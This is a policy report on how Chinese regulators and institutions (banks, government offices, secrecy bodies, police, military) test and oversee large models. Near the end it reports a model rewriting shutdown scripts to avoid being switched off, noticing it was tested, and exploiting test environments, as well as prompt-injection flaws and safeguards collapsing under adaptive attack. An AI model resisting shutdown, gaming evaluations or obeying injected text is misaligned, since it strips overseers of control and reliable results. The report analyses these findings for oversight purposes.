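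Credit officers may behave differently, because lending decisions take longer and involve more documents. But Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, found a related problem when they had online volunteers predict whether borrowers would repay. The volunteers couldn't reliably judge the algorithm's accuracy or their own, and they didn't rely on the algorithm more when it was performing well. Bankers should know more about lending, but they will have the same difficulty if the bank never tells them which recommendations turned out to be wrong.

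Showing the officer the model's reasoning may not help. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI recommendation whether or not it was correct. This is a problem for the NFRA's approach, which requires the bank to store a reasoning path that it will naturally show to the officer. If the reasoning is persuasive but unfaithful, it could weaken the human check.

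A better model can also make its reviewers less careful. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for objects in cluttered images. Participants missed 16% of the objects when one image in ten contained one, and 30% when only one in 100 did. If credit review worked the same way, cutting the model's error rate from 10% to 1% would reduce the errors that get past the officer from 1.6% to 0.3% of decisions. The better model is still worth having, but these errors would fall about fivefold instead of tenfold.

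Workload probably matters even more. If a bank receives 400 applications a day and writing each memo by hand takes 90 minutes, it needs 86 officers working seven hours a day on them. If the model drafts the memos and an officer needs 25 minutes to check each one against the accounts, the bank needs 24. With ten officers, each application gets about ten minutes, which is enough to read the memo but not to check it. A human makes the final decision in all three arrangements, and the third would look the most efficient in an annual report.

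The NFRA sets no minimum review time and no limit on cases per reviewer. A bank can measure the quality of its reviews by adding files with known errors to the officers' queues, but it has to make sure that none of these files results in a real loan.

Counting how often officers overrule the model is easier but much less informative. Officers who overrule 2% of recommendations may be catching every mistake if the model is wrong 2% of the time, but they are missing at least 80% of its mistakes if it is wrong 10% of the time.

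The point at which officers see the model's advice also matters. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the system made them think first, for example by asking for their own decision before showing the AI's. Participants liked these designs less. To avoid slowing down every case, a bank could have officers decide first only on the largest loans and a random sample of the others. The sample would also show how often officers disagree with the model when they haven't seen its advice.

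### Documented practice at banks

Ping An Bank has the best-documented response to the Opinions. On 30 September 2026 it announced that its board had approved AI management rules, the first that any listed Chinese bank had disclosed. Compliance Week's *China's Ping An Bank adopts board-level AI rules* (2026) reports that the rules follow the NFRA's principle of user accountability. According to an AI-generated summary published with a report by the news agency 财联社, the board's strategy committee is in charge and the bank had more than 450 large-model uses by the end of June.

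If one in ten of those uses is high-risk, the risk management committee has 45 cases to consider. At 20 minutes each, they would take 15 hours, and 20 minutes isn't long to examine a tool that affects thousands of loans. The committee could reasonably ask specialists to examine the evidence first, as long as it sees the error rates and any disagreements among the specialists. Ping An's strategy committee can't approve high-risk uses as part of its general oversight, because the NFRA assigns those approvals to the risk management committee.

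In August, Ping An's chief financial officer, Xiang Youzhi, said that this year's AI pilots had produced isolated successes and that "digital employees" were helping staff work more efficiently (金融界). Xiang also said that the bank has strict standards for the results of technology projects. Those standards are commercially sensible, but they don't show how often digital employees make mistakes or how often staff notice them.

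The Asian Banker describes practice at some of the largest banks but does not give its sources. China Construction Bank combines AI lending recommendations with expert review, which is close to what the NFRA wants. ICBC uses its large-model platform in more than 20 areas of business, including corporate lending and retail credit, and Bank of China had 274 internal AI uses by mid-2025. At China Merchants Bank, nearly 98% of employees had completed basic AI training by the end of 2025.

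Training on this scale could help staff recognise typical errors, such as a figure copied from the wrong row, but it probably won't stop them from trusting the model too much. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, found that automation bias affected experts as well as beginners and that training or instructions couldn't prevent it. The bank would do better to combine training with manageable caseloads and tests that use known errors.

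Smaller banks are adopting AI too. Jiangsu Su Merchants Bank reported more than 90 AI applications in March 2026 (Jiang, 2026, *Lenders bank on smart tech for upgrade*). Such a bank has to meet the same approval and review requirements as ICBC with far fewer specialists. The NFRA encourages large institutions to share their technology and management experience with smaller ones, which could help with testing. The smaller bank would still need to repeat the tests on its own borrowers' files, because a model that reads large manufacturers' accounts well may misread those of a family restaurant.

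Some evidence links AI adoption to greater risk at Chinese banks. *Artificial Intelligence and Risk-Taking in Banking* (Ongena, Drăgan and colleagues, 2026) studied major listed banks from 2013 to 2024. A one-standard-deviation rise in its index of AI use was associated with a fall of about 22% in the next year's Z-score, a measure of how far a bank is from insolvency. The link came mainly from more volatile earnings and lower profits, and was stronger at banks with little liquidity or unstable funding.

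This is a reason to take the NFRA's caution seriously, but it isn't strong evidence about large models. The index includes cloud computing and big data, and most of the period came before banks used large models. Banks that were already taking more risks may also have invested more in technology. A better test of the Opinions would compare loan losses and wrongful refusals before and after banks introduced the required reviews.

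### The 2021 standard and the promised technical framework

In 2021 China's central bank published JR/T 0221-2021, a standard for evaluating the security, explainability, accuracy and performance of AI algorithms in finance. It gave banks a common way to assess the scoring and fraud-detection models of the time. Those models usually produce a number or a category, which a bank can compare with what later happened. A credit memo written by a large model can be wrong in many more ways, such as by leaving out a lawsuit, so the standard is now mainly useful for the older kinds of model.

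In point 28 of the Opinions, the NFRA promised to work with other departments on a more current technical framework for the secure development and use of generative AI in banking and insurance. The framework is meant to standardise risk grading and clarify the standards for secure development. The NFRA gave no deadline and doesn't appear to have published the framework by early December 2026.

For now, two banks could give the same loan tool different grades, apply different explainability standards and record different information as its reasoning path. Some variation is reasonable, because a tool that drafts memos for ten experienced officers needs different controls from one that handles thousands of small loans. But supervisors will find it hard to compare the two banks unless both banks at least define errors in the same way. The most useful additions would be a common method for measuring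 errors after human review and a definition of the reasoning path that includes inputs, tool calls and model versions. The NFRA could also require banks to report how many cases each reviewer handles a day, which is easy to count and would quickly show where reviewers have too little time to challenge the model's output.

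## Government offices, state secrets and defence

Government departments got guidance on large models eight months before banks and insurers did. In October 2025 the CAC and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, issued the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*, which set out how departments at every level should choose, test and run the models. The guidelines cover 13 uses, from answering residents' questions to inspecting bridges and predicting natural disasters. The agencies call the text a "basic reference" and plan to adjust it as departments gain experience, so it carries less weight than a departmental measure.

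### Filed models and specialised models

For general uses, such as answering questions and drafting documents, departments should adopt only filed models that have proved themselves on the market. For specialised work, such as supporting law enforcement or predicting market risks, they may train a model on expert knowledge and specialist data. The CAC and NDRC don't repeat the filing condition for specialised models, so it is unclear whether it applies to, for example, a model that advises an officer on how to handle a case.

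Some specialised tasks may have no filed product, and the filing tests would reveal little about how well a model analyses a case. But without one, the department has to rely almost entirely on its own tests for the uses where a mistake can do the most harm.

Even for general uses, a filing number isn't sufficient assurance. On 6 December 2026 the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau, which had organised police inspections of filed models that year, said that filing is an entry procedure and not proof of safety. An organisation that builds a public service on somebody else's filed model must register the service and assess its safety independently. The bureau also warned that a company will get no credit in an inspection for written rules it can't prove it followed, and that those rules may even be used as evidence of poor management.

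### Shared systems

The CAC and NDRC want departments to share models. Provinces and central departments may run them centrally and offer them to lower levels over the e-government external network, which carries unclassified government work. Prefectures follow their province's requirements. Counties and lower levels should "in principle" use the computing power and models of the government above them rather than build their own.

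In practice, local governments still do a lot of their own building. In early 2026, Minhang District in Shanghai invited bids of up to 18.5 million yuan for a platform to manage several models, help departments build agents and apply security controls. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the guidelines, because Shanghai's districts rank above ordinary counties and the platform could run models that the city supplies. However, the district still adds its own documents, agents and access rights, which need testing.

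Sharing a model lets one skilled team test it thoroughly on behalf of many small offices, but it also spreads any mistake to all of them. A provincial test can also hide local failures. If a model serves 100 counties and has outdated benefit rules for three of them, it could get every question from those three wrong and still score 97% on a test of 1,000 questions, ten from each county. Each county should therefore test the model on its own local rules. About 300 questions would usually be enough to reveal an error rate of 1%.

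### The "assistive" role

Departments must keep the model in an "assistive" role and define the limits of its use. The CAC and NDRC don't specify where assistance ends. Shanghai's Qingpu District plans to add AI as an assistive tool to existing procedures, including the 12345 public hotline, where the quality of dispatching depends on the experience of individual staff.

If a caller reports a smell of gas and the model files the call as a billing complaint, an employee may not read it until the next morning. A person still makes every formal decision, but the model's sorting determines what that person sees first. The hotline should test the tool separately on past emergency calls, because there are so few of them that errors would barely change the average over all calls.

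The limits matter more as the tools begin to carry out tasks themselves. In August 2026 Guangdong launched an AI toolkit for its public servants. *从“会聊天”到“能办事”，政务AI迈出关键一步* (People's Daily, 2026) presents it as a step from chatting to getting things done. When a tool only drafts a notice, an official can correct it before anyone else reads it, but if the tool also sends the notice, the official needs to approve it first for the tool to still be just assisting.

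### Tests before launch and checks in use

Before launch, a department must test six things. The guidelines only list them, so the table illustrates what each could mean for an assistant that answers questions about welfare benefits.

| Item to test | Example |
|---|---|
| Model algorithms | Does a small change in wording change the answer? |
| Generated content | Do the eligibility rules it gives match current regulations? |
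| Application functions | Does a completed form reach the right office? |
| Configuration | Can one resident open another's conversation? |
| Connected data | Does the document collection contain repealed rules? |
| Vulnerabilities | Can hidden text in an uploaded file change the assistant's instructions? |

This list is better than the one for filing because it covers the finished system and its documents. But the CAC and NDRC set no pass mark for any item and don't require a particular laboratory to do the testing, so a department could comply by testing each of the six items with 20 questions.

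Once a service for the public or companies is running, the department must review its content. Options include manual review, automatic filtering and cross-checking by several models. If each answer takes one minute to review, a city that receives 20,000 questions a day would need 48 employees reviewing for seven hours a day to check every answer. Most cities will therefore depend on the automatic methods, but cross-checking can miss errors that the models share.

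Departments must also audit their logs regularly and monitor the system's response times, accuracy and security in real time. Software can measure response times automatically, but someone who knows the right answers has to check accuracy. A city could have staff check 50 random answers a day. If they found 15 errors among 1,500 answers in a month, the true error rate would probably be between 0.6% and 1.6%. That is precise enough to notice if a new version doubles or triples the rate.

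### Later standards and local pass marks

The CAC and NDRC promised national standards for evaluating government models. A voluntary standard on the technical capabilities of these models, the Internet Society of China's T/ISC 0079-2025, had already taken effect in August 2025. TC260 also has a specification for the secure use of large models in government, which is separate from the government guide among its six sector drafts.

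In an account published by Huanqiu, Integrity Technology, the testing firm mentioned earlier, describes how it used the TC260 specification in 2025. The firm tested a provincial government's assistant before launch, covering both the model and the system around it. It helped to fix several potential faults, including inaccurate content and output that exceeded the assistant's authority. The firm concluded that the check had removed the key hazards, though only a second, independent test could show how many it missed.

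TC260's January 2026 draft guide to secure AI use would require each party involved to have a capability level at least as high as the application's security grade, so a department couldn't give a high-risk system to a contractor qualified only for simple ones.

The strictest record-keeping rules are in a draft mandatory standard for government mobile apps. *如何接入AI服务有规定！政务App强制国标征求意见* (袁, 2026) reports that an app with an AI service would have to log what users enter, what the model answers and when a person intervenes. For agents, the log would also include the decision path, tool calls and access to data. Apps could call only approved outside interfaces. The comment period ended on 25 August 2026, according to the CAC's notice. These logs would help an investigator find out why an assistant gave a resident the wrong advice, although an agent's written account of its decision path may be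 as unreliable as the reasoning in a credit memo.

The clearest figures for accuracy come from local buyers. Shenzhen's fourth list of AI applications it wants companies to develop includes a government services assistant that should answer more than 90% of questions correctly, recognise at least 95% of users' needs and get good ratings from over 90% of users. At 90% accuracy, a resident who needs three correct answers to complete an application would get all three about 73% of the time, if errors are independent. Good ratings are weak evidence of accuracy, because people usually rate a conversation before they find out whether the advice worked.

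Shenzhen also has preferred testers. Under its 2025 funding guide, a developer can receive up to 5 million yuan for a government AI product already in use. Officials assessing the product may consult performance and safety reports from bodies such as the AI laboratory of the Digital Shenzhen Joint Innovation Centre. They may also consider a user report organised by the department that requested it. That department knows the work best, but it may be reluctant to report that its own project failed.

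Some purchases include testing tools. Putuo District in Shanghai wants its platform to include a model evaluation system, detect sensitive words and comply with the cryptography rules. The evaluation system would let the district repeat a test after each update without hiring a laboratory, as long as its staff write questions that resemble the district's work.

### Keeping secrets out of unclassified models

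The State Secrets Law, which 新华社 published after its revision in February 2024, defines a state secret as a matter concerning national security or interests that, under a legal procedure, only certain people may know for a certain time. Government offices also have "work secrets", which aren't state secrets but could cause some harm if they leaked. The CAC and NDRC want departments to keep state secrets, work secrets and other sensitive information out of unclassified models. They require "guardrails" on what staff enter, and secrecy management from the choice of a model to its retirement.

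A filter that checks prompts for secrets can catch many mistakes but not all. *航天涉密信息保密审核大模型增强方法* (2024), a paper on screening aerospace documents with a large model, reports that its method found 96% of classified items on the researchers' own test set of 1,000. If an office's staff sent 20,000 prompts a month and 25 contained secrets, a filter with that detection rate would miss about one a month. If it also wrongly stopped 2% of the harmless prompts, staff would see about 400 false alarms a month and 24 correct ones, and some would learn to reword a prompt until it got through.

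The filter is also hard to test. The best test would use real secrets, but then the test set, and perhaps a filter trained on similar material, would need to be protected as classified. A filter on an ordinary office network probably has to rely on classification markings, keywords and invented examples, so its test score may not show how well it detects paraphrased secrets.

The guidelines also warn of leaks from combining sensitive data. A catering order, a road closure and a change to a staff rota might each be harmless but together reveal the date of a confidential visit. The 2024 law requires offices to protect data that become a state secret when combined. An assistant with a search tool makes such data harder to protect because it can gather scattered documents in seconds. A filter that reads one prompt at a time may also find nothing wrong with any single prompt.

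No one can review every combination of documents in advance. A collection of 1,000 documents contains 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three. An office can reduce the risk by limiting how many collections one assistant can search and by checking the combined answer as well as the separate documents. Both measures make the assistant less useful, because one of its main uses is bringing scattered information together.

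Someone also has to decide whether a model's output is secret. The secrecy administration's classification rules, in force since May 2025, distinguish original classification from derivative classification, which applies to secrets that arise from handling already classified material. A summary of a classified report is a fairly clear case of derivative classification. A new conclusion drawn from 50 unclassified documents has no classified original, so an official would have to compare it with the official lists of secret matters. An office that generates hundreds of summaries a day may not have enough authorised people to make these decisions.

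### Classified systems

The CAC and NDRC leave models on classified systems to the National Administration of State Secrets Protection and want departments to introduce these models "steadily". The general rules for classified systems are public. The most sensitive information a system stores or processes determines its level. DigiChina's *Management Rules for Multi-Level Protection of Information Security* (2007) link each level to the MLPS grades and set minimum intervals for a secrecy inspection or system test.

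| Level | Harm if the information leaked | Protection at least equal to | Inspection or test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret (*mimi*) | Harm to national security or interests | MLPS level 3 | Every two years |
| Highly secret (*jimi*) | Serious harm | MLPS level 4 | Every two years |
| Top secret (*juemi*) | Especially serious harm | MLPS level 5 | Every year |

These rules are almost 20 years old, and the secrecy administration may have changed the intervals since. The 2024 law requires regular risk assessments without giving a frequency. Under regulations from the State Council (国务院, 2024), a body that the secrecy administration has set up or authorised must test a classified system. A secrecy department at city level or above must then approve it before anyone uses it. This is stricter than the rules for unclassified government models, which let departments choose their own tester and approve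 the launch themselves.

If an office trains a large model on 10,000 ordinary documents and one top-secret report, it can't easily prove that the model will never repeat part of that report. Under the highest-level rule, the cautious course is to treat the whole model as top secret, so most of the staff who could have used it lose access. The office can avoid this problem by keeping the report in a separate document store, which the model searches only for authorised users.

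Companies that integrate classified systems or develop weapons need a secrecy qualification. Like the certificates for security firms, it covers the organisation and its procedures. The secrecy administration doesn't generally publish its detailed technical standards or test results, so outsiders can't tell whether the testers examine a model's accuracy or only its protection against leaks. They also can't tell how many classified systems use a large model.

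### Policing

The guidelines describe how a model can help law enforcement officers record case data, look for clues, write case reports, and find legal provisions and similar cases, and how it can suggest ways to proceed. These tasks need different evidence of the model's reliability, because an officer can check a legal provision in a minute, but a false clue may lead to weeks of investigation of an innocent person.

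When a model searches for something rare, most of its alerts can be wrong even if its accuracy is high. If 100 of a million records involve a real offence, a model that correctly classifies 99% of both kinds of record will flag 99 of the real cases and 9,999 innocent ones. Fewer than one in 100 of its alerts will be right. A police force should therefore ask a supplier what share of alerts were correct in realistic use, which the supplier can't work out from a test set in which half the cases are real.

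Public evidence about how police actually use large models is limited. CAICT's *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age* lists more than 50 models that provincial and local governments had deployed for various purposes. CSET, which translated the report in 2024, inferred that these models were strengthening state surveillance, because many of the governments concentrate on detecting and suppressing unrest early. The inference is plausible, but a list of deployments can't show how often police act on a model's output or how often that output is wrong.

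In *The Party's AI* (2025), the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which receives much of its funding from governments, describes AI tools throughout China's criminal justice system, from policing to courts and prisons. In 2022 the Supreme People's Court publicly ruled out AI making decisions in place of a judge, however advanced the technology becomes. Limiting AI to an assistive role constrains police less, because many of their consequential choices, such as whom to question first, never reach a judge.

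Oversight is also harder to assess from outside. The Ministry of Public Security inspects other organisations' networks and models, but it also leads the police forces that use such tools. For classified police systems, the ministry and the secrecy administration jointly arrange testing and approval. Internal checks may be rigorous, but defence lawyers and researchers have no public test reports to examine.

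### The armed forces

Military purchasing is only partly public. China's Government Procurement Law doesn't apply to purchases that involve national security and state secrets, and it leaves military procurement to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) still publishes many notices for less sensitive purchases, and researchers have used them to study its interest in AI.

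*Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) identified 343 AI-related contracts among more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020. That is about 0.5% of the records, but it doesn't measure AI's share of military purchasing because the most sensitive contracts are missing. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) studied 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. Although award notices are good evidence of who sells what to the PLA, they provide little evidence of assurance, because buyers normally record acceptance tests and their results in unpublished documents.

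Chinese military writers discuss trust in AI more openly. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found defence experts worried that AI systems were not yet trustworthy enough for combat. Their concerns included systems that nobody could explain, vulnerability to attack and a shortage of good data. The PLA hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so it has little recent combat data for training or testing models. Exercises and simulations can fill part of the gap, but they reflect their designers' assumptions about how an opponent will behave.

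The main disagreement is about speed and human control. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) quotes a PLA scholar who expected combat to become too fast for human minds, forcing commanders to hand decisions to machines. A commander who must approve every action may then lose to an opponent who doesn't wait. The counterargument is that a fast system can also make a mistake before anyone can stop it. Commentators in PLA Daily, the armed forces' newspaper, have argued for AI that assists commanders without replacing them. These articles show what military writers consider important, but they aren't procurement requirements, and some of the concerns may be meant to attract more research money.

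Published research can be just as hard to interpret. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers, including some from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had built a model called ChatBIT from Meta's Llama and trained it on about 100,000 military dialogue records. The researchers reported that it outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but they didn't explain how they had measured performance or say whether the model had entered service. An AI researcher at Meta pointed out to Reuters that 100,000 records was a small training set for a large model.

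Official commitments concern human control more than accuracy. In a 2021 position paper for the United Nations, China called for weapons systems that use AI to remain under human control. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and US President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They didn't announce a way to verify this. Verification would be difficult even with access to the command system, because an inspector could confirm that a person has to give the order but couldn't determine how much that person relies on a model's assessment of an incoming attack.

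## How deployed systems compare with the rules

Nobody outside the armed forces can check how well a military model works, but researchers can examine commercial products, servers connected to the internet and models with published weights. They have gathered a fair amount of evidence about attacks and leaks, and far less about everyday accuracy, such as how often a bank's tool misreads a contract.

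### Faults in products and exposed servers

In 2025 China's national computer emergency response team, guided by the CAC, ran the country's first official vulnerability hunt on large-model products. The 559 security researchers who took part examined 15 models and applications from ten companies. They found 281 vulnerabilities, 177 of them specific to large models, such as those that allow injection attacks. Most of the products served the public and had presumably gone through filing, so filing evidently leaves many vulnerabilities in place.

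That is an average of 19 faults per product, but the number depends on how hard people look. The totals also don't show how serious the faults were or how quickly the companies fixed them. A hospital that wants to estimate how many faults remain in its system could have two teams search separately. If one team finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 of these are the same, the usual estimate of the total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The teams have found 25 different faults, so about five remain. The true number will be higher if some faults are hard for everyone to find.

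Many organisations host models themselves, and some leave the server open. In February 2025 the Chinese security firm QiAnXin found 8,971 servers running Ollama, a popular program for using downloaded models. Of the 6,449 that were active, 88.9% had no protection against outsiders. A stranger may be able to use the model on such a server, delete it or install a different one.

A larger scan suggests that the problem isn't specific to China. In January 2026 the security researchers SentinelLABS and Censys reported about 175,000 exposed Ollama hosts in 130 countries, found over 293 days, with just over 30% in China. Nearly half of all the hosts let the model call tools, so an intruder might be able to do more than ask it questions. The two scans differed in method and period, so they don't show a trend. Many of the machines probably belong to hobbyists, and neither total shows how many belong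 to hospitals or banks.

At least one organisation has had documents leaked this way. In late 2025 the Ministry of State Security described an employee who broke the rules by processing internal files with an open-source AI tool. The computer allowed access from the internet by default and had no password, and someone at a foreign address downloaded sensitive material. State security officials have also publicised the case of a researcher who leaked secret information by pasting core data and experimental results into an AI writing app. The ministry chooses which cases to publish, so these cases show that such leaks happen but not how often.

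Leaving a server open is also becoming more dangerous, because attackers can download better models. CAISI, the US testing centre, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and beat GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model for this kind of work in June 2026.

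### Restrictions on agents

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can read files, send messages and run programs on its user's computer. It became popular in China in early 2026. In March, Bloomberg reported that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices warning them not to install it on office devices. The same month, Shenzhen's Longgang District drafted subsidies for companies that build on OpenClaw.

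These policies are compatible, since a start-up's test machine holds fewer secrets than a bank employee's laptop. The restriction is easy to check because an IT department can search its computers for one named program, but it doesn't cover the next popular agent or one the bank builds itself. A bank's own agent could have the same access to customer files, and the bank would then have to decide through its approval process whether that access is safe.

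The authorities haven't published the notices, so it isn't clear whether they all amount to a ban or some let staff apply for permission. There is also no public count of how many organisations found OpenClaw on their machines or removed it.

### Independent tests of current models

The most detailed recent test of a Chinese model that organisations can host themselves is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia, a safety consultancy in Beijing, tested the August version of DeepSeek's main model in five risk areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the strongest open and proprietary models in all five, and it was considerably safer than the April version.

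The model's safeguards were much weaker against determined attackers. When testers adapted their attacks to its responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Additional guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that FAR.AI, a US research group, had earlier called the model's built-in safeguards brittle in high-risk areas.

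Guardrails that run on DeepSeek's servers don't come with the downloaded weights. A hospital that moves the model onto its own servers to protect patients' records may therefore make the model easier to misuse. It can add its own guardrails, but Concordia's results with guardrails wouldn't apply to them, so the hospital would have to repeat the tests.

The results on shutdown matter most for agents. Without guardrails, the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases to avoid being switched off, compared with 12% with guardrails. If an agent had a 12% chance of resisting each shutdown, independently of the others, it would have about a 72% chance of resisting at least one in ten. Operators therefore still need a switch that the agent can't reach, even with guardrails.

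Concordia advises caution with these percentages because the model often recognised that it was being tested, particularly in the standard tests of shutdown resistance. The model could behave better or worse in a real control room. It also sometimes searched for the answers or exploited weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem. Concordia checked the logs for this, which makes its findings more credible than a score alone.

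DeepSeek paid for the work, but the fee didn't depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek couldn't change or block the findings. Tencent also hired outside firms to test its Hy4 model before its November release.

Older results are now mainly useful as history. In 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four US ones on 19 benchmarks. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the DeepSeek models were far more vulnerable to attack. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of plainly malicious requests overall when under attack, compared with 8% for the US models. R1-0528 is several versions old, so that figure isn't a reliable guide to V4 Pro. CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026 and put its capabilities about eight months behind the frontier, but a capability ranking doesn't measure resistance to attack.

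CAISI found earlier that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking censored its answers heavily in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish and Arabic. A model's qualified rate on Chinese questions may therefore be a poor predictor of its answers to a bank's English-speaking customers, so the bank should test every language it offers.

### What developers tell deployers

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it manages serious risks from its models. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. By the next day the document was no longer on the company's website, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). The article gives no reason for the removal, so it isn't clear whether DeepSeek has withdrawn the policy or only the page.

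Under the policy, DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest existing ones and assigns it a tier in each risk area. 赵 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* that the model's overall ranking doesn't affect these tiers.

| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Main conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight models | Pass the normal assessment |
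| L2 | Level with or above those models, but below the frontier | Analyse how close the model comes to the company's red lines, reduce the risks and get approval from its ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Also show a sufficient safety margin below the red lines, and record it internally |

Every model that DeepSeek plans to publish must also be tested without the guardrails on its servers. This is sensible because a bank or hospital would receive the model without them.

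However, the tiers are relative to other open models. If a competitor publishes a more capable one, DeepSeek's next model could fall from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer. The rationale is that a weaker model adds little to what attackers can already download. That makes sense for deciding whether to publish the weights, but a power company needs to know what the model could do on its network, which doesn't depend on what competitors have released.

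The model cards that DeepSeek promises with each release are more useful to deployers. According to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, these cards and the accompanying technical reports must identify the version, its intended uses and known limitations, and describe the training data and how DeepSeek handled personal information in it. They must also summarise the safety results, including outside tests, and explain the decision to release the model.

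A bank could use this information to confirm that it has the version DeepSeek assessed, and to rule out a model with known problems reading badly scanned documents. But the four risk areas don't include ordinary factual errors, so a model could reach L1 in all of them and still misread interest rates. The policy doesn't require DeepSeek to publish the safety margin for an L3 model. The ethics committee can invite outside experts, but its members come from the company's management and teams. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, questions whether companies will keep commitments they set themselves when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

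Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, gave a more specific warning in August 2026. It announced that it would delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). A utility could use the delay to fix known flaws in its systems before attackers could download the model, though two weeks is short for equipment that can be stopped only during planned maintenance.

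Alibaba and Tencent plan instead to reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to 观察者网. This should make the models less useful to attackers, but could also make them worse at finding flaws in a bank's own software. A bank that uses a model to find such flaws should compare the old and new versions before updating.

### How hospitals and banks validate models

Zeng, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek's "Low-Cost" Adoption Across China's Hospital Systems*, reported that at least 300 hospitals had begun using DeepSeek's models since January 2025. They worried that the models could give plausible but false answers and that doctors might rely on them too much. R1, the model behind most of the hospitals' enthusiasm, had come out only that January, so few of these hospitals can have had time for a trial large enough to detect a change in doctors' errors.

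The number of hospitals using the model doesn't show that any of them tested it badly. Some may have used it only to draft letters, or run it alongside their normal procedures for months before relying on it. Nobody appears to have published a representative survey of how Chinese hospitals or banks validate large models, so the share that test on their own cases is unknown.

Such a survey is feasible. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2023 survey answers from 2,425 US hospitals. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own data, and 44% had checked for bias. The survey mostly concerned conventional models that predict, for example, which patients will deteriorate, and these are easier to check than a large model's written advice.

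Chinese hospitals could estimate a model's rate of serious errors much more precisely by pooling their results. If 300 hospitals each checked 50 of the same model's answers and found no serious error, they could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 0.02%, or one in 5,000. One hospital checking 50 answers could only show, with the same confidence, that the rate was below about 6%. The pooled figure would be meaningful only if the hospitals used the same version for similar work and agreed on what counts as a serious error. It could also hide a higher error rate at a hospital with an unusually bad document collection.

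### Court cases and penalties

In January 2026 the Hangzhou Internet Court publicised its decision in what Chinese media called the country's first lawsuit over an AI hallucination. A user had asked a chatbot about a university and received wrong information about its campus. When the user objected, the chatbot's reply promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if the information was wrong. The user sued the chatbot's operator for 9,999 yuan and lost.

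The court held that the chatbot's offer didn't bind the company. It also held that a provider of this kind of service is liable only if at fault, and that this company had taken reasonable care by warning users about errors and using retrieval to improve accuracy. The user hadn't shown any actual loss.

A bank or hospital shouldn't rely much on the decision. The chatbot company gave out general information, whereas a bank uses a model's output to make its own lending decisions. The NFRA also holds the bank responsible. Warning users that "AI can make mistakes" would be a poor excuse for charging a borrower the wrong rate, even if it may count as reasonable care for a free chatbot.

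Most publicised penalties are for unlawful content or missing procedures. In 2024, for example, a district cyberspace office in Chongqing warned an AI writing website for generating prohibited material and suspended its writing function for 15 days. The CAC's 2026 campaign also targeted misuse. No bank appears to have been publicly penalised for putting a large model into credit work without testing it properly. The NFRA's Opinions are less than six months old, so inspections may just not have finished. Inspectors may also have trouble proving a violation because the Opinions set no error rate.

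### Four causes of the shortfalls

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts problems in managing risks from the most advanced models by cause, because different causes need different remedies. The causes are a lack of scientific or technical consensus, a poor fit with established risk management, and poor implementation of what people already agree on. A similar division works for China's sensitive sectors, with a fourth category for evidence that exists but isn't public.

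| Cause | Example | Most useful remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No agreed measure | A tester can't tell whether an agent that accepts shutdown in a test would do so in a control room | Research on more realistic tests |
| A measure that doesn't match the use | A hospital chooses a diagnostic assistant by its filing number | A test on the hospital's own cases |
| A rule not followed | An employee processes internal files on a computer open to the internet | Enforcement, and software with safer default settings |
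| Evidence not published | The water ministry evaluates Shangshan's capabilities but hasn't released error rates for its flood forecasts | Disclosure to the people who rely on the forecasts |

The lack of an agreed way to measure an agent's safety may partly explain the notices about OpenClaw. A bank can't set a pass mark without one, and keeping the agent off office computers is a reasonable response in the meantime. But this doesn't excuse the lack of an error rate for loan extraction, which staff can measure by comparing the extracted figures with the contracts.

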